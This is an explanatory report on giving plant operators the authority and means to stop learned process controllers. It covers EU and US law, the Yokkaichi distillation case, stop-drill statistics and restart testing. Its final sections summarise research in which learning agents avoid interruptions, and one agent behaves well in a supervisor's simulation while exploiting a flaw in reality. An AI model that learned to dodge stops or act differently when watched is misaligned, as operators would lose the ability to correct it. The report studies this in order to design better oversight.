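A learned controller creates a weaker form of the same pressure, because the production figures show each hour on the fallback but not the loss that a stop prevented. An operator on the example column who stops a harmful plan may have to explain a loss of 20,000 dollars, even though the stop prevented a loss of 500,000 dollars.

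Reminding operators that they are allowed to stop the controller may help. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, other passengers went past without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but repeating such reminders to operators takes almost no effort.

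### Protecting people who stop in good faith

A stop is in good faith if the operator honestly thought at the time that the fallback might do better. The company should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for such a stop, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. The promise should also cover an operator who considered a forecast carefully and let the plan run.

It need not cover deliberate misuse. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. In a control room, far fewer people have access to the button, and the log shows who was on shift.

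California's refinery rule contains several protections worth copying. Employers must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down, so that warnings are not forgotten. Employees may report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days. A review at least every five years must examine whether incentive schemes discourage people from reporting hazards. A plant that pays bonuses for the hours a learned controller is running has this problem, and could solve it by excluding the hours after an operator stops the controller.

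Under another part of the rule, an employer may reject a safety review's recommendation only for listed reasons given in writing, and may not call it infeasible on cost alone. A plant could hold managers to the same standard when they want to restart a controller against the operator's advice.

Records can protect operators or be used against them. A saved copy of the forecast shows what the operator could have known, which helps defend them if an investigator tries to blame whoever was closest. But a long form after every stop would feel like a punishment. The software can save the screen and measurements automatically, so that the operator only has to write a one-line comment.

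### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. An industrial controller can fall into that class under Annex III if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also qualify if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body.

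In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed what counts as a safety component. The term now covers a component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

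The learned controller on the example column optimises purity and steam use, but it also moves the steam valve, and a bad move could raise the pressure. The definition does not mention other protections, so the company should not assume that the automatic trip keeps the controller outside it. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes draft European Commission guidance under which realistic failures can make a system high-risk, whatever its stated purpose. To be high-risk, the column's controller would also have to belong to a product that meets the Annex I conditions. Many learned controllers in chemical plants will probably not be high-risk, but one that keeps the pressure safe in a city's heating network is likely to be.

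None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the date they start to apply to the Annex III group, which includes critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

| Where the learned controller is a high-risk safety component | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| A listed product other than machinery, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
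| Machinery, through new requirements in machinery law | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amended Act does not settle whether retraining a controller on new data counts as a significant design change. A company that retrains every few months should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

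### What the Act requires of a stop

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight as amended, requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Those people must be able to disregard or override its output "in any particular situation" and, under Article 14(4)(e), to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

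"The system" in that sentence means the AI system. The software can halt safely and still leave the plant unsafe, for instance if a steam valve stays where a bad control move left it. But the article's stated aim is to reduce risks to health and safety, so the sensible reading is that the plant must be safe as well. On that reading, handing control to tested PID loops should satisfy the requirement, but a button that cut power to a reactor's stirrer might not.

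Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A company that made its overseer ask a manager's permission before every stop would find it hard to argue that the overseer had the necessary authority. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so one operator may stop an industrial controller alone.

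### The rules for machinery

The European Union regulates machinery separately, under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive and mainly concerns powered equipment with moving parts, such as pumps, presses and robots. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, gives the regulation's corrected start date as 20 January 2027.

The regulation requires a control that can bring a machine safely to a complete stop, and the stop control must take priority over the start control. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. If a control system's behaviour or logic is wholly or partly self-evolving, the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. These last two requirements would clearly apply to a controller that keeps learning in service, but it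 is less certain whether they apply to one whose weights are fixed after training.

Under the Digital Omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including Article 14 on human oversight. Manufacturers of AI-controlled machines will therefore have to provide for human oversight. The new requirements do not have to reflect Article 26, which includes the duty to choose overseers with enough authority, so that duty will not automatically apply in factories that use these machines. Employers will still have their ordinary duties under workplace safety law.

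### Rules and guidance in the United States

Perez finds no AI-specific law in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is fairly close to the subject because it covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. It requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as NIST's. The Act leaves the deployer to decide in that policy who may stop and restart the system.

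The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia and other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure to keep people involved in important decisions and to build in failsafes, so that an AI system can fail without disrupting the process.

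Older safety laws apply whatever software runs the plant, and they give public authorities powers to intervene. If a US workplace safety inspector finds an imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order, because the inspector cannot close the plant. The federal environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. In Europe, the Seveso Directive on major accident hazards requires governments to prohibit the use of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers take far too long to use when an operator has 20 minutes to act on a forecast.

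### What the law leaves open

Perez argues that stopping a dangerous system depends as much on institutions as on stop buttons. A complete set of rules would specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. It would also specify what follows a late or mistaken stop and when operation may resume. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none deals fully with coordination, restarting and what must be preserved.

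The study also examined about 1,400 incidents of harm from the AI Incident Database, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly technical in cases of physical harm, and mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic and social harm. For a plant, this suggests building a working fallback before writing rules about who may use it. However, the physical cases include vehicles and robots, and much of the technical problem is already solved in a control room with a working stop button.

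Perez's criticism of the EU AI Act is only partly right about who may halt the system. Together, Articles 14 and 26 give the people the deployer assigns the ability to stop it and require that they have authority. But the Act leaves open how that authority is shared among an operator, a supervisor, a remote engineer and a vendor, who may all be able to access the controller.

As Perez says, the law also leaves open what evidence is needed for a stop. An overseer may override the system in any situation, without meeting a stated threshold. Article 26(5) separately requires the company to suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. This openness mostly helps a plant, because a threshold written for every kind of high-risk AI would almost certainly be higher than one in 26.

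Perez's argument is strongest on what happens after a stop. Neither article sets conditions for a restart, protects an overseer who stops a system needlessly but in good faith, or makes clear who is responsible for a stop that comes too late. Companies and courts will have to settle these questions using employment, contract and liability law.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a non-binding guide to help companies prepare for Article 14. It recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a plan for restoring the process that the system supported. Under the guide, the deployer chooses how much autonomy to allow and writes the oversight procedure, while the supplier documents how to interrupt the system. The same gaps remain, because the guide does not specify who in the company may stop the system, on what evidence, or who may restart it.

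For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, which amounts to approval mode. It discourages letting the system act first when a person can only reverse the action later. An operator stop based on a forecast falls between the two, because the controller acts without approval but the operator can intervene before harm occurs. AESIA's examples are an insulin pump and a programme of family aid, where a delay for approval may be acceptable. A plant that relies on an operator stop for a high-risk controller should be ready to explain why approving every move would be impractical or less safe.

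The Commission has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could settle some of the open points. A company that installs a controller before they are published should write its own answers into the operating procedure, including which jobs carry authority on each shift.

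## Introducing the controller and testing the stop

Before a learned controller runs the plant alone, a company can test whether operators recognise a harmful forecast and whether the fallback keeps the plant under control. Giving operators written authority to stop the controller doesn't guarantee either. The company can also hand over control in stages.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The best-known example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional control had failed to keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The published accounts come from ENEOS Materials, its supplier Yokogawa, and trade articles that rely on the two companies.

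The project began in August 2020 and had four stages.

1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president, puts the training at about 30 trials.
2. Engineers compared the controller's proposed moves with past and live plant data. Yokogawa (2022) lists what they checked, including what the controller did when problems occurred and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.
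3. For six months the column ran in approval mode. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system.
4. The controller then moved the valves itself, within fixed limits. The existing alarms and safety systems stayed active, and operators could stop the controller and return to normal operation.

The first long test of direct control ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. Control Global reports that no operator took over and that the column made no off-specification product. The companies had set 30 days as the measure of success and scheduled the test just before a maintenance shutdown. The controller has now been in use for more than four years. It cut steam use by about 40 percent compared with what the plant had used to maintain the level under manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). The saving would have been smaller compared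 with a good conventional controller, but no one had managed to build one.

Operators came close to using the stop. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They turned out to be right to let it run, but phoning for permission uses up time in which an operator could prevent harm. The accounts describe no drills that would show how quickly an operator could have stopped the controller in an emergency.

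The two accounts also differ on what happened after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use, while the later account describes a new version starting in April 2022. It is therefore unclear whether the 35-day test covers the controller now in use.

Other plants have gradually lengthened the runs or given the controller more of the process to control. At a Kawasaki refinery owned by a different ENEOS company, a learned system adjusts nine valves on a butadiene unit. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) describes a two-day trial, repeated tests and then continuous operation from January 2023. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that Yokogawa introduced its controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia in three phases,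 each covering more of the process.

### Why Google gave up approving each move

Google's data centre cooling system also started by advising operators, who found the recommendations too laborious to carry out. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, add that the operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment. The operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

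Yokkaichi probably differed because its operators were already setting two valves every 15 minutes, so typing in a recommended value added little work. Google's cooling could run on automatic rules, so every recommendation was an extra task. Approval mode can therefore last for months where it replaces manual work, but where it replaces automation, operators will soon tire of it and may start accepting proposals without reading them.

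Operator fatigue is a reason to end approval mode or to have the controller propose fewer changes, but it is not evidence that the controller is ready to run alone.

### What should justify direct control

Six months of approval mode produce about 4,400 hourly plans. If engineers examine them all and find none harmful, they can be 95 percent confident that the share of harmful plans is below about 0.07 percent. The same result over the 840 hours at Yokkaichi would lower the limit only to 0.36 percent, above the example column's break-even share of 0.285 percent. Engineers have to include the proposals that operators rejected, since those are the most likely to have been harmful. They should also give less weight to long quiet periods.

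Approval mode also leaves gaps in the evidence. When an operator rejects a bad move, the plant never enters the state the move would have caused, so nobody learns what the controller would have done next. The operator's task also changes when approval mode ends, from answering each proposal to noticing a harmful forecast among hundreds. A good record of approvals therefore provides almost no evidence about the hit rate.

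Before giving the controller of the example column direct control, a designer could reasonably ask for:

- at least 1,050 separate proposals in a row with none harmful, including feed changes, hot and cold weather, and periods with equipment out of service;
- an engineer's explanation of every proposal that operators rejected;
- forecasts that were about as accurate as their stated range of uncertainty;
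- successful stop drills and live handovers with the same version of the controller.

The first direct runs should then be short, with an engineer present.

An outside reviewer would make this evidence more convincing. Yokogawa's head of products told Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023) that the company had checked the Yokkaichi model against Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plants. According to Yokogawa, a manager from each company had sat on the committee that drew up such guidelines, which gave them relevant expertise but made the check less independent. The head of products also called for third-party guidelines.

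### Running a stop drill

In a stop drill, an operator sits at a copy of the control panel connected to a simulated plant, and engineers mix harmful plans in with the ordinary ones. The simulated plant should use a different model from the one that makes the forecasts, because otherwise every forecast would be perfect and the drill would be too easy.

Engineers can introduce a harmful plan on the example column by freezing a temperature gauge's reading or by bringing back an early version of the controller that mishandled feed changes. They can also have someone radio the operator about an open bypass valve while the forecast still looks normal. The plant's existing hazard studies are a good source of other faults to test. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the revised Japanese guidelines clarify how assessing AI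 relates to these traditional studies.

During the drill, the operator should handle the usual alarms and paperwork, and should not know how many harmful plans to expect. Some sessions should contain none. Engineers should also include harmless plans that look strange, so that the drill measures needless stops.

The test measures the time from when the first forecast of harm appears on the screen until the simulated plant is in a safe state. On the example column, the PID loops need six minutes to reach a safe state after the operator presses the button, so ending the measurement at the button press would make the result look much better than it is. A harmful plan counts as caught only if the plant is safe within the time to harm. Recording when the operator noticed, decided and acted shows which step to improve.

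### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose operators catch all 20 harmful plans in a set of drills. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)^20. That chance is about 5 percent when m is 14 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the drills rule out only miss rates above roughly 14 percent. The table gives the same limit for other numbers of drills and shows how much one miss changes it.

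| Harmful plans planted | Highest plausible miss rate, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 29 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

The right number of planted plans depends on what the plant wants to show. If one plan in a hundred is harmful and operators needlessly stop 5 percent of the harmless ones, the stop on the example column pays for itself as long as operators catch more than about 20 percent of the harmful ones. Operators who catch 14 of 20 planted plans probably have a true catch rate between 46 and 88 percent, which is well above that threshold.

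The false-stop rate needs more trials because it is small. If operators stop 5 of 100 harmless plans, the true rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent. At 11 percent, the stop would need a hit rate of about 45 percent to be justified, which is just below the likely range for that rate. So 20 harmful and 100 harmless plans would be barely enough to justify the stop as a protection against impure product. Claiming that operators miss no more than one harmful plan in a hundred would take 299 drills without a miss, or 100 afternoons at three drills an afternoon. A plant that needs such reliability should get it from the safety system.

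These limits assume that the trials are independent and that the planted faults resemble real ones. If ten operators each face six harmful plans, one weak operator could account for most of the misses, so the plant should look at individual results as well as the total. Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and operators will probably do worse against a fault that nobody foresaw.

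### Testing the handover and the restart

Engineers need the live plant, with the controller behaving normally, to check that the button is wired correctly and that real valves respond to the PID loops, because a simulator cannot show either. An operator presses the button in steady operation, and engineers check that the valves don't jump and that the loops hold the column steady for an hour. They then repeat the test at high and low feed rates and during a planned feed change. They should run one test with the forecasting computer switched off, because the stop has to work without it. These hours can count towards the operators' regular practice on the fallback.

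The restart needs its own test, especially if the controller has a memory. Some learned controllers build up an internal summary of past measurements to make up for what the gauges don't show. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied such a controller steering a simulated drone through traffic, where a supervisor sometimes took over for a while and then handed back control. After an interruption, the controller's memory held less usable information about its task and the drone was more likely to collide. The changed memory led to different moves, which changed the flight path, which changed the memory further.

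The controller's inputs included the drone's actual recent turns, so telling a controller what happened during a stop may not be enough. Conrad and colleagues redesigned the memory to account for interruptions. Their best design cut collisions after an interruption by 74 percent and did no worse without interruptions. The results come from a simplified simulation, and a column changes far more slowly than air traffic. A controller that chooses each move from the present measurements alone does not have this problem with interruptions, but a column's purity is often hard to measure, which is a good reason to give its controller a memory. Engineers should therefore simulate restarts after stops of ten minutes, an hour and a day before trying one on the plant.

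### Judging a stop when the harm never happened

A log has to let an engineer reconstruct the situation later. Besides the saved screen and the operator's comment, it should contain:

- the version of the controller and the contents of any memory;
- the forecasts for the controller and the fallback, with the feed they assumed;
- the valve positions and measurements from before the stop until after the restart;
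- the times of the forecast, the stop, the return to a safe state and the restart.

The engineer then has to judge separately whether the operator acted reasonably and whether the stop saved money. The first judgement depends only on what the operator could know at the time, and is useful for training and for treating operators fairly. The second depends on what the controller would have done, including in conditions nobody could have predicted, and is useful for deciding whether the plant should keep the stop.

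To estimate the chance that the stop prevented harm, the engineer starts a second plant model from the state at the moment of the stop and runs the same version of the controller with the feed that actually arrived. The engineer repeats this 100 times with slightly different starting states and model settings. If 30 runs end with impure product, the stop had about a 30 percent chance of preventing harm. The engineer also has to add to the model anything the operator knew that the instruments did not show, such as an open bypass valve, or the operator's best stops will look unnecessary.

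The log should record the probability that each stop averted harm instead of a yes or no. Suppose that three of ten stops on the example column have probabilities of 90, 40 and 30 percent, and the other seven have 2 percent each. The expected number of justified stops is 1.74, or 17 percent of the total, well above the break-even share of 3.8 percent. An engineer who counted only the stops that probably averted harm would have recorded one, or 10 percent.

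Hindsight can distort these reviews, so whoever judges the operator's decision should see only the records up to the moment of the stop, mixed with records of plans that the operator let run. If conditions have not changed and the controller runs well after the restart, the stop was probably needless.

### When stops become training data

A stop can change a controller that keeps learning in service or that engineers retrain on the plant's records, but not one whose weights stay fixed.

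The first effect is that stops remove some situations from the data. After a stop on the example column, the records show the PID loops keeping the product pure, but not the impure product that the controller's plan would have made. A controller retrained on these records may continue to overrate the plan. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) identifies this difference between data with and without an interruption as central to the problem. Deleting the interrupted periods does not solve it, because that can also bias the training.

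The second effect is that the controller can learn to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outside work more important. In a plant, a controller might learn to prefer moves whose harm appears only after the forecast hour ends.

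Orseau and Armstrong's main result, from 2016, is that some learning methods avoid the second effect. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r just received and the estimated value of the next state s′, multiplied by a discount γ below 1. Two standard methods use different targets:

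Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually carried out next.

If an operator's stop forces a poor action a′, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the previous action. Q-learning updates that estimate using the best available action, whatever the operator did. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that it eventually learns what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Standard Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its target uses an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the forced one.

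The proof requires a process with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and a controller that keeps trying every action in every state forever. The stop must also be slightly unreliable, or it could keep the controller from ever exploring some situations. In one version, a stop takes effect at step t with probability 1 − c/ln(t), where c is at most 1. If c = 1 and the controller moves every five minutes, then after nine and a half years a stop would still have a 7 percent chance of not taking effect at a given step. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it does not limit how biased the controller could be after a month. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method can be adapted easily, and named policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful case.

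No plant would accept an unreliable stop button or endless experiments, but engineers can come closer to both in a simulator, where a failed stop hurts nobody.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested what happens when a supervisor relies on an imperfect simulation. The task had a flaw that a controller could exploit for extra reward. Before each real task, the supervisor simulated the controller and aborted the task if it exploited the flaw in simulation. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting the task. In all 100 training runs, an evolution strategy, a method that keeps whichever policies earn the most reward, learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

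That is the worst outcome for a stop based on forecasts. It required a controller that could tell the simulation from reality and that learned from being stopped. A plant can make the simulation harder to recognize by adding realistic gauge noise to the simulated measurements, and it can prevent the controller from learning from stops by keeping them out of the reward. It should also compare the controller's real moves with the forecast ones, since a persistent difference may be the only visible sign of the problem.

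Some engineers may still want the controller to learn from stops, because a justified stop indicates what operators consider harmful. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows why this information is not enough. In its simulated moon landing, a supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A controller trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. One that was also penalised for departing from its earlier policy learned to land. A column controller trained only to avoid stops could similarly operate so cautiously that it saved no steam.

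The safest practice is to keep the weights fixed in service and retrain offline. Engineers can mark the stopped periods in the records, use a simulator to fill in what the controller would have done, and turn each confirmed cause of harm into an explicit penalty or limit. The retrained version should go through the stop drills again before it takes over the valves, and should return to approval mode if its moves differ much from the previous version's.
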